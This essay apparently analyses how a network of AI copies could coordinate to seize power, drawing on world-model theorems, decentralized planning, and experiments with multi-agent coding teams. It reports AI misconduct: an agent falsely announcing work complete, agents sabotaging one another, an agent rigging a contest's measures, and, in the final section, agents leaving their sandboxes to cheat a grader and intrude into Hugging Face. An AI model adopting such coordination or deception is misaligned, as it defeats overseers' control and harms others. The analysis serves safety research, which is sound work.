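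The extension to partial observation gives only modest support for applying the theorem to a network trying to take power. The goals in this extension still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, the agent commits to an option and then wanders at random until it has made all the attempts, which works only because there is no time limit. Such a network would certainly face time limits, and Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. An agent that sees nothing useful could also be optimal for goals about its own observations without knowing how the world works.

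In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes a different approach to partial observation, requiring only a low average failure rate over a set of prediction tasks and asking what the agent must remember to achieve it. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what happens next. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them will bet the same way in both cases and do badly in at least one. How much the agent must remember depends on the tasks, because it doesn't need to keep distinctions they never test.

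### Where a network could keep its model

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for a single agent. Applying it to a network is a fairly direct inference, because an agent in the theorem is only a rule for choosing an action given a history and a goal. The history can be everything that all the copies have observed, and the action can be everything they do at one moment. If the whole network is competent enough to meet the theorem's condition, its joint policy determines a world model. That competence will be harder to reach because each copy acts on local information, but the theorem still applies if the network reaches it.

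The theorem doesn't specify where the model is, so no single copy of the AI needs to have all of it. Brooks's robot Toto, whose map was spread over many small modules, was an early, small-scale example.

Researchers have since spread world models across separate agents. In *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), each agent learns its own world model from its own observations and actions and from other agents' messages. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) describes agents that develop shared symbols, which serve as knowledge distributed across the group.

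The agents in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) do not communicate. Each one estimates the state of the whole team from the part it can see and acts on this estimate. This improved coordination in five simulated environments, and further experiments extended the method to swarms of 40 agents and markets of 60 producers. The estimates were much better for the centre of the team than for differences between its members, so a rough estimate was enough. However, the method still depended on a central view, because the rule for choosing actions came from earlier training in which the complete state was visible.

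The network must also be able to use a model that is scattered across its copies. Each either-or goal in the proof depends on a single probability, so a network could handle each one by sending it to a copy that knows that probability. Most long projects require decisions that draw on more than one piece of knowledge. If one copy knows how a bank will respond and another knows how a regulator will, a decision that depends on both requires some way to combine what they know. Messages, a shared medium or an orchestrator might do this.

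### One aim or many

Theorem 1 assumes competence at many goals, but a network that pursued only power would have just one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) showed in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that a policy optimal for a single reward provides exactly N log₂ m bits of information about an unknown world with N states and m actions.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, an agent with one fixed aim could work from a lookup table that lists the right action for each state. The table takes about 46 bits, while a complete model of the same world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. Such a table makes precise the idea of an agent being pre-tuned to the future.

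Between these extremes, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that an agent which can reliably bring about a limited set of results must have a partial world model that covers them. For example, a robot arm that can reliably pick up any block with nothing on top of it needs a model of what happens when it grasps one, but not of everything else that could happen on the table.

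A network can also keep its model small by sticking to a routine. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a hidden coin. At each step the agent either flips the coin or leaves it alone, then gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. A full model of this world needs infinitely many states, because the agent could leave the coin alone for any number of steps, and each new reading changes the odds. But if the agent always flips again after leaving the coin alone for one or two steps, only finitely many situations can arise, and a finite model covers them.

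Taking power is formally one aim, but in practice it probably involves many. The network would need to get money, computing power and people's cooperation, and deal with obstacles as they came up. A network that can pursue whichever of these sub-goals becomes necessary already has much of the general competence that the theorem assumes. A lookup table or a routine would be enough only if it covered every situation the network encountered.

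### Opponents who adapt

Theorem 1 assumes that the transition probabilities never change, but opponents would try to change them. An attack that works today may fail tomorrow because someone has replaced a password. The probabilities could stay fixed if the state of the world included the opponents' knowledge and intentions, but then the network would be unable to observe much of the state, and the number of states would be enormous.

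The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent defeat. If the operators delete every copy, the network has no action left that could bring it back.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption of a single fixed world. Their agent is in one of several possible worlds and must learn which from experience. Suppose that an administrator grants a request for access in one world and starts an investigation in the other, and that the moment of asking looks the same in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both worlds must remember something that distinguishes them. In a network whose copies forget everything after each task, this memory would have to be stored in a shared medium.

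But the hidden world stays the same for the whole episode, so the result does not cover opponents who change their tactics in response to the network. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* has the same limitation, because its agents observed only actors that followed fixed policies. The paper leaves for future work the case of actors that adapt to mislead the team.

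Nobody has therefore proved that a network needs a model when it faces opponents, which is the situation that matters most for taking power. It may still need one, and Kirsh's argument is if anything strongest in that situation, since an agent cannot perceive what an opponent is going to do.

### A model is not a plan

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for many different things, from simulators that an agent can run to policies that contain a model only implicitly. Theorem 1 proves only that the agent has the implicit kind. An outsider who could give the agent enough goals could work out how its world behaves, but the agent itself might be unable to consult that information. Richens and colleagues likewise say they proved that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning.

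An agent can use a world model to plan while it acts. Zhu also describes using simulated experience from the model to improve a policy beforehand, so that the agent can later act without planning. Similarly, an office worker can leave a burning building by following the arrows, without planning a route. A network could also pursue a long-range aim without planning if someone, or some training process, had computed its joint policy in advance.

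## Plans made beforehand and carried by every copy

Computer scientists and control engineers have long studied how to work out a joint policy before anyone acts. In the standard problem, several agents share a goal but see different things and cannot freely pool what they see.

### The decentralized control problem

The usual formal version is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or **Dec-POMDP**. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), describe a world with a finite number of states. At every step, each agent gets its own observation and chooses an action. The combined actions determine how likely each next state is and what reward the group receives. The agents share this reward, so they have no conflict of interest. Their aim is to collect as much reward as possible, on average, within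 a fixed number of steps.

A local policy gives one agent's action for every sequence of observations it might receive, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. Whoever computes the best joint policy needs the transition probabilities of the whole problem, the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns. The agents only have to look up the action for the observations they have received and take it.

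The number of joint policies grows extremely fast with the number of times the agents act. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts three times can face seven histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 local policies, and two such agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies. If each agent acts five times, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even for two agents, deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a correct guess in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of them. No method can solve every case in polynomial time. Researchers generally believe that NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and if it is, the worst cases take more than exponential time. By contrast, a single agent that sees the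 full state can find its best policy in polynomial time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the added difficulty of decentralization to the lack of a common belief. A single agent with a partial view can summarize everything it has seen as a list of probabilities, one for each state of the world. Agents with different histories have different lists, and none knows the others'.

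The 2002 proof centers on a puzzle about covering a huge board with square tiles, where only certain tiles fit next to each other. The environment gives each of two agents a random position on the board, and each agent has to name a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit for neighbouring positions. They can be sure of never losing only if both work from the same valid tiling of the entire board. Answering is trivial once they have the tiling, but finding one can be extremely hard. A side length of a million takes only 20 bits to write down but gives a board with a trillion squares.

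This result is about finding the best plan in the worst case. A network would need only a good enough plan, and approximate methods for finding one exist. The methods available in 2002, however, could guarantee at most a plan that no small change would improve. Still, working out the simple local rules that agents follow can take an enormous amount of planning.

### An imaginary coordinator

Agents usually have some information in common, which makes the planning easier. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a general method for using this common information.

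Suppose two shopkeepers in the same chain both read a forecast, which predicts either a storm or no storm. Each also sees whether their own stock is high or low, and has to decide whether to order more. The chain's profit depends on both decisions. Each shopkeeper can face four combinations of forecast and stock, so each has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256.

A coordinator who reads the forecast but cannot see either shop could send each shopkeeper a rule, such as "order if your stock is low". Nayyar and colleagues call such a rule a prescription. Each shopkeeper has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. Finding the best pair for each of the two forecasts means checking 32 pairs instead of 256 strategies. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint strategy of the shopkeepers corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice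 versa, so the smaller search still finds the best joint strategy.

The shopkeepers do not need an actual coordinator, because its choice would depend only on the forecast, which both have read. Each can work out which two rules it would send and follow the one meant for them.

The method also works over many steps. The agents follow a fixed protocol to put some of their past observations and actions into a shared memory, which they all remember. The imaginary coordinator uses this memory to estimate the state of the world and what each agent might privately know, and this estimate is the common belief that a Dec-POMDP otherwise lacks. When the memory grows, the coordinator updates the estimate and issues new rules, and every agent can repeat the calculation for itself. The calculation can still be enormous, because the coordinator has to choose among rules that cover every possible private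 observation.

Agents that all do the same calculation can therefore replace a central planner. Stopping one of them would not stop the planning, whereas stopping an orchestrator would. But the network still has a global plan, and every agent can reconstruct it. The agents must also use exactly the same method, including how to break ties between equally good pairs of rules. Copies of one model have an advantage here, though the randomness in how language models choose their words can remove it.

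How much the agents can adapt depends on how much information they share. If the shared memory stays empty, the imaginary coordinator gets no new information, so it can issue all its rules at the start with no loss.

### Robots with a blueprint

A Harvard team used this principle in three climbing robots that build structures out of bricks using only local sensing (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014, *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*). Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) emphasises that the robots have no supervisor and don't communicate with each other, and that the same instructions would work for five robots or five hundred. If one robot breaks down, the others carry on.

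The robots do have a blueprint, however. A user specifies the finished structure, and a program turns it into a map that gives the final height of every stack of bricks and marks one-way paths between them. Petersen (2014) explains in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* that a structure can have many workable maps, but all the robots must use the same one, so they receive it before building starts.

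The paths matter because the robots can climb only one brick at a time and cannot lower a brick into a gap between two others. A few badly placed bricks could therefore block the work permanently. The program searches for a set of paths that avoids such traps and rejects the structure if it finds none. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of stacks.

Once the map is ready, each robot picks up a brick, finds the first brick of the structure, climbs on and follows the arrows. It keeps track of its position and remembers the heights of the last few stacks. Where the map calls for another brick, it compares the neighbouring heights, and if they meet the conditions, it moves past the spot, turns around and puts the brick down. Werfel proved that robots following these rules never block their own progress and always finish the structure.

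The map does not assign particular bricks to particular robots. A robot that finds a brick already in place moves on, so the robots divide the labour by responding to the growing structure, a process called stigmergy that termites also use to build mounds. But every robot carries a description of the finished building, whereas biologists know little about how a termite mound gets its shape.

### Training together, running apart

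In machine learning, training can take the place of the blueprint program. Developers train a group of agents in simulation on a shared reward, then let each agent run separately. The survey *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Applications* describes how Sartoretti and colleagues trained robots to build a structure chosen by the user. In the tests, every robot ran its own copy of the trained policy, without communicating and without traffic rules written by an engineer.

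A plan that comes from training may work only among the agents that trained together. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a two-player cooking game. In one kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves averaged 145 points with their usual partner and −81 with a partner from an independent run of the same training. Each run had settled on its own arbitrary conventions.

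Copies of a single trained model would not have this problem with one another. But a network could have it when its operators introduce a new version of the model, because the old and new copies might not share all their conventions.

### Ten sites

Copies of one model may also reach the same conclusion without having trained for the task. How useful this is depends on whether the copies need to do the same thing or different things.

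Suppose two copies have to meet at one of ten sites and cannot communicate. If each picks a site at random, they meet 10% of the time. If both follow the same rule, such as taking the first site in alphabetical order, they always meet.

Now suppose ten copies have to cover all ten sites, one each. The alphabetical rule sends all of them to the same place. Random choice succeeds with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that identical copies cannot beat this by adjusting the odds. If N copies choose independently among K sites with the same probabilities, the chance that all their choices differ is at most

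(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With ten sites and no assigned roles, the chance that all copies choose different sites is at most 90% for two copies, 30% for five and 0.04% for ten. The chance that they all choose the same site can reach 100%. Shared knowledge therefore helps copies agree, but makes it harder for them to divide the work unless something assigns roles.

Extra copies can make up for some of this. Ten copies that choose at random cover six or seven sites on average, and fifty cover all ten about 95% of the time. The copies would duplicate work, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did, but a network with plenty of computing power could tolerate that waste in a search. Duplication would be a much bigger problem where a second visit to the same site raises the alarm.

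Serial numbers solve the problem completely, since copy 7 can take site 7. Someone usually hands out the numbers, but copies with a shared medium can also assign their own. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which every agent broadcasts a random bit string and the agents then sort the strings. If ten copies each post a random six-digit number, the chance that any two are the same is less than 0.005%. Each copy can sort the list, find its own rank and take the matching site. This needs only one round of messages, and no copy is in charge.

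### How language models do at this

People who must agree without communicating often use a **focal point**, an option that stands out to everyone. For example, many people asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind and compared them with people in two earlier experiments, one from Amsterdam and one from Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer depended more on culture.

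Models from the same family agreed more often. More reasoning did not help them agree. One model often ended its long explanations by picking the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the options. Copies that use this shortcut will agree only if they see the options in the same order.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can even make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She should remove the wall, since they have not agreed on what the light means.

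GPT-5.2, playing Alice, paid about 75% of the time. When the instructions said that Bob was an identical copy of the model, it paid only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time, it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so the light carried no information. The model acted as if it and its copy shared a natural code, but it had no consistent code. Giving both players a short set of written principles led them to choose the safe 5 points consistently.

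The newer coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested did much better. Each agent was a language model with programming tools. It wrote a program for both players, tested the program against itself and revised it. Each run started without access to programs from other runs. In the kitchen where agents trained against copies of themselves had scored −81 with unfamiliar partners, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partner and 172 with one from another run. Programs by different models also worked well together. During play, each program used only its own observations and memory.

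Both better models and the chance to test a plan probably contributed. Hayler and colleagues found that greater capability did not reliably help when a model had to decide on the spot. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to remove the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Chirra's agents also had complete rules for the game and could simulate it as they worked. A network planning to seize power would have neither a complete set of rules for the world nor the ability to simulate it.

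Crowding is clear in He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. Sixteen copies of a model searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each could see the past results of three neighbours. Of 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid. Adding one sentence that told the copies to make their first choice at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 100. Even then, the copies soon gathered in one place. By the last round they were two or three cells apart on average, compared with ten for groups of people, so they had largely stopped exploring.

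Randomness from outside the model can help throughout a task. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents on a lattice saw only their own state and their neighbours', and could choose to roll a die. With 81 agents, conflicts fell to zero, and the agents then stopped rolling.

Yuan and colleagues gave two copies ten steps to collect eight objects. One version tested division by counting an object only if exactly one copy chose it, and the other tested agreement by counting it only if both did. One copy was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

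| Instructions | Success when they must divide | Success when they must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
| Predict the other copy, then respond | 73% | 87% |
| Work out a division from the scene and the labels | 99% | 100% |

The labels alone helped little, because nothing connected "Leader" with particular objects. Predicting the other copy helped with division but made agreement less reliable. The last method is close to the imaginary coordinator, because both copies compute the same division of labour from what they can both see, and each takes its own part.

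### When the world departs from the plan

The main objection to such a plan is that its makers cannot foresee everything. The Harvard robots can cope with unexpected changes to a half-built structure, because their rules depend on which bricks are in place. But no robot could decide that the site had become unsuitable and that the group should build something else. Opponents of a network would try to create situations its plan didn't cover, and a joint policy that covered all of them in advance would be impossibly large.

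The best reply is that capable copies don't need to store the whole plan. They must share a method of planning beforehand, but if they then all read the same news, each can work out the same new plan. Nayyar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a designer who fixes every rule at the outset and a coordinator who chooses rules as shared information comes in.

An experiment with simulated commuters shows that copies of a model can change course together, and that this may not help them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two roads every day. The trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. When a daily message named the less crowded road, the trip averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers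 would see the message and switch. About 96% of the copies then stayed on the crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. This lasted for all 100 rounds, although a copy that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road.

In another version, the experimenters replaced the warning with plain travel times halfway through. In the next round, between 96% and 100% of the copies chose the emptier road, moving the traffic jam to that road. Travel times took several more rounds to improve. Giving the copies different information worked better. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 65 minutes when only five copies received the warning and the rest saw travel times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 were warned. The difference in information served the same purpose as assigned roles, but the experimenters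 had to arrange it.

Replanning from shared news therefore works best when the copies need to do the same thing, or already have roles that the new plan can use. The news must also be common knowledge, meaning that every copy knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A copy that has read about a change of plan, but cannot tell whether the others have, may be the only one to act on it. A copy that discovers something by itself can follow a rule that the plan already contains for that case. Otherwise it has to post the news and wait for the others to read it, and an opponent may be able to read it too.

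## Orchestrators and leaderless teams on long projects

When a hospital moves to a new building, each ward can pack its own equipment. But someone has to notice that the pharmacy must open before the first patients arrive, and that nobody has been assigned to move the blood bank. If the new lifts fail their inspection, someone has to decide whether to postpone the move.

The case for an orchestrator is that any long project requires splitting the job into parts, putting dependent steps in order, noticing gaps, and deciding when to change course. Noticing gaps is probably the hardest of these for local agents, because an agent that sees only its own part has no reason to look for tasks assigned to nobody. Identical copies of an agent could all work out the same new plan from shared news, but each would then have to keep track of the whole project, whereas with an orchestrator only one agent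 has to.

Software projects are a good test of this argument, since they can involve thousands of dependent steps and anyone can run the result to see whether it works.

### How an orchestrator works

The company Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, has described its orchestrator in detail. Its engineer Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how it directed hundreds of agents as they built a web browser in early 2026:

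1. A root planner reads the user's goal, looks at the current state of the code and writes specific tasks.
2. If one part of the project is large enough, the planner creates a subplanner that takes full charge of it. Subplanners can create subplanners of their own.
3. A worker picks up a task and finishes it on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers.
4. The worker adds its changes to the shared code. It also writes a report for the planner that set the task, including any problems or discoveries.
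5. The planner reads the report, looks at the latest code and writes new tasks.

By design, the root planner writes no code and doesn't know which worker will take a task, or whether one already has. In an earlier version, one agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and judge when the project was finished. It began to stop other agents, do the work itself and announce that the project was complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles.

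An orchestrator can therefore manage knowing only the goal, the main parts and roughly how far along each part is. The workers and the code hold the details, so the team as a whole may have a detailed world model even though the orchestrator does not.

The outline also has to change as the work goes on. Cursor tried having a planner write the whole plan before work began, and some agents then went in unhelpful directions until the next round of planning.

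Several planners with partial outlines can also get in one another's way. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared an older and a newer version of the system, both with planners, on a new task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. In one pair of runs with the same model, the older version produced three packages for the database language SQL because planners duplicated one another's work. It also had more than 70,000 conflicts between edits before the engineers paused it. The newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

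Planners in the newer version were told not to let two parts of the project decide the same question, and agents recorded their design decisions in shared documents. The agents also kept a guide that every new agent received at the start. Lin likens this to the way ants coordinate, so even a team with a planner can depend partly on stigmergy.

### A controlled comparison

Cursor's engineers were improving a product and changed several things at a time, so their reports don't separate the effect of having a leader from the effects of the other changes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The study used six sets of tasks and nine models, for a total of 260 configurations.

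In an **independent** team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The agents in a **decentralized** team debate one another, and a **centralized** team has an orchestrator. A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator, and its other agents also exchange some messages. The standard team had three agents, plus the orchestrator if there was one.

The table shows how much the success rate changed relative to a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks.

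| Task | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web search | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial questions divide well among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, which divide badly, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three turns. A centralized team turned these steps into separate assignments and used much of its budget on messages. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on these tasks, and the best, the hybrid teams, did 39.1% worse.

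The planning losses include a 41.5% loss for decentralized teams, so they count against splitting up such tasks, with or without a leader. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) instead takes them as evidence that rigid orchestration holds agents back and that fully decentralized teams should replace it.

It is also weak evidence about long projects. The tasks took only a few steps, and each attempt was limited to about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words), which the agents in a team had to share. A network with plenty of computing power could exchange many more messages.

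Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes in coordination multiply. Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8 and centralized teams by 4.4. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and do not count wrong answers. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% of tasks for independent teams and 53% for a single agent. Error amplification was probably highest in independent teams because nobody checks their work, whereas an orchestrator can compare answers before combining them and agents in a debate can challenge one another.

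On average across all six sets, decentralized teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and centralized teams 46.3%. Having a leader made little difference overall. Success depended more on whether the task divided well and whether anyone checked the work.

The models, all now more than a year old, were GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, including some smaller versions. Kim and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models, but only on web search. Decentralized teams beat centralized ones with one model, lost with another and tied with the third, so their advantage in web search may not be robust.

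The most reliable finding was that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents this threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal principle. The rule has little bearing on a seizure of power, because a single agent can hardly achieve that already.

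### A browser and a compiler

Cursor's first team of agents had no leader. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how agents of equal status used one shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Many held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have.

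Replacing the locks with a simpler method helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers, with a judge that decided after each round whether to continue. This team wrote a browser with more than a million lines of code in about a week. Lin later acknowledged that the browser fell far short of polished software.

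A month later, Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a leaderless team had done much better. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. With no orchestrator, each copy chose what seemed the next most obvious problem and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder.

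In two weeks, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites. But it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on one type of processor. The programs it compiled also ran slower than those GCC compiled with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

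Several differences could explain why one leaderless team succeeded and the other failed. Cursor's agents had to queue for a single file, whereas Carlini's had a separate file for each task, and the two teams used different models. The most important difference is probably the tests, on which Carlini spent much of his effort. Each failing test showed the agents something that was missing, gave them a task of manageable size and let them check whether they had finished it. Lin describes nothing comparable for the equal agents at Cursor.

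This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel was effectively one large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program, which compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

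Checking the files separately still missed some faults, because certain pairs of files worked alone but failed together. Finding those pairs took another method.

The agents did the programming without a leader, but Carlini did some of what an orchestrator would do. He specified parts of the design in advance and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. He introduced stricter checks when new features kept breaking old ones. Most importantly, he saw why the team was stuck and changed how it worked. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates programming.

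### Larger teams

Appointing a leader does not help much if nobody can tell whether the work is good. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents given 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some teams chose their own structure, some were told which groups to form, and some had a "CEO" that assigned work. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Ordinary software tests can check whether a game runs, but they cannot check whether anyone would want to play it.

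The model had a much clearer effect on how the agents worked together. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did real work on shared files and had a high acceptance rate.

A search for security flaws suited a leaderless team much better, because searching is easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. Agents running Mythos Preview built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Independent agents with assigned search areas found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the team's finds lay outside the assigned areas, and within them the two methods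 were about equally efficient. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the freedom to choose where to look was probably the team's main advantage. A separate agent still acted as a central check, deciding which of the team's finds were new and valid.

In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to make a choice without anyone collecting all the facts. Each agent knew something the others did not, and the facts all four knew pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so an orchestrator that gathered the facts could have helped the other groups a great deal, but the Mythos 5 groups much less.

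The best results for leaderless teams come from Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. Their agents have no roles and never address one another. They publish finished pieces of work in a shared store, search it, and cite the earlier entries they build on. Unlike the agents on the German wikis, which never built an index, these agents have a search engine. It ranks each entry that matches a query by

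score = s + (relevance of the entry) / (relevance of the best match)

Here s is a weight between 0 and 1 that starts at 0. Each new citation of an entry moves s part of the way towards 1, and s shrinks over time if nobody cites the entry again. Each search shows an agent only a few top results, so the amount it has to read per search doesn't increase as the team grows.

Qi and colleagues used the same collection of web-search questions as Kim and colleagues. With a small open model, the success rate rose from 38.1% for one agent to 65.3% for sixteen. Removing the citations lowered the score for eight agents from 60.0% to 40.8%. On a different task, finding contradictions in software manuals, performance was still improving at 128 agents, the largest team tested.

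With the same amount of computing, the leaderless teams beat a system with an orchestrator at searching the web, proving mathematical statements, repairing software and finding contradictions. They were also harder to disrupt. When each agent randomly missed a fifth of its steps, the system with an orchestrator lost more than half its score. A leaderless team of eight that missed four fifths of its steps still solved 22% of the proofs, compared with 49% when every agent was present.

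A shared store also seems to avoid much of the cost of talking. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns T in a team of n agents grew roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, eight agents would need about 109 turns, 15 times as many as one agent. On the web-search questions, eight of Qi's agents needed only 5.4 times as many turns as one, because they could reuse work that other agents had published.

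However, these tasks were all separate problems with definite answers. A computer could check each proof, and no proof depended on the one before it. The results show that leaderless teams can find things and combine what they find, but they don't show that such teams can complete a project with thousands of steps that depend on earlier ones.

### Can a shared test replace the orchestrator?

Defenders of leaderless teams can reply that the compiler project did have thousands of dependent steps, and that a good enough test suite took the place of an orchestrator. The suite split the job into parts, showed what was missing, and put the steps in a rough order, because an agent cannot pass an advanced test until the basic features work. Every agent could run the tests, and the loss of any one agent would not have affected the suite.

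The counterargument is that the test suite was itself a global specification. People had specified in detail beforehand what a finished compiler must do, and GCC provided a working example whenever the tests were not enough. Cursor's SQLite project supports this. Its agents never saw the test suite used to grade them, but they had the manual, which planners turned into tasks. Every run of the newer system eventually passed the whole suite. So tests and planners can substitute for each other, but both teams started from a detailed description of the result that people had written.

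The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions a larger project of the same kind, in which a team of 64 copies of Claude Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days to move Bun, an existing program, from one programming language to another. The old program already defined what the new one had to do.

The rejoinder is right about where the knowledge came from, but a specification is not quite a global plan. Compiler tests describe the finished product but not every step towards it, and the agents found most of those steps themselves. A leaderless team can apparently do without a global plan if someone supplies a specification that can be divided into parts the agents can check separately. When the specification can't be divided this way, as with the Linux kernel, someone has to find a new way to divide the problem, which requires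 understanding how the parts fit together.

Agents could check some parts of taking power locally, such as whether a payment has arrived or a password works. But no test suite covers the whole undertaking, and there is no working example to compare it with, as there was with GCC. Even if every local check passed, the network's opponents might still be able to reverse its gains.

The network might write its own test. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to convert the same program into a different language, and they began by sabotaging one another. In several runs with Mythos 5, they then agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave way. So agents can set up a shared test without outside help. But the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and the contest decided which version would win without checking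 whether anyone wanted the program converted.

On a long project, some agent would have to decide what counts as progress for all the others, and revise that standard when they got stuck as Carlini's team did. That agent would be doing an orchestrator's most important work, even if it never gave an order. Nobody would have to appoint it, since some agents in the July 2026 network became coordinators without being asked.

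## The July 2026 agent network and its coordinators

The coordinators of July 2026 emerged from ExploitGym, a test in which every agent had to work alone. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to break in through that flaw. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, each in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them found a shared medium, and they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Their goal was to cheat the automated grader, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how the grader worked.

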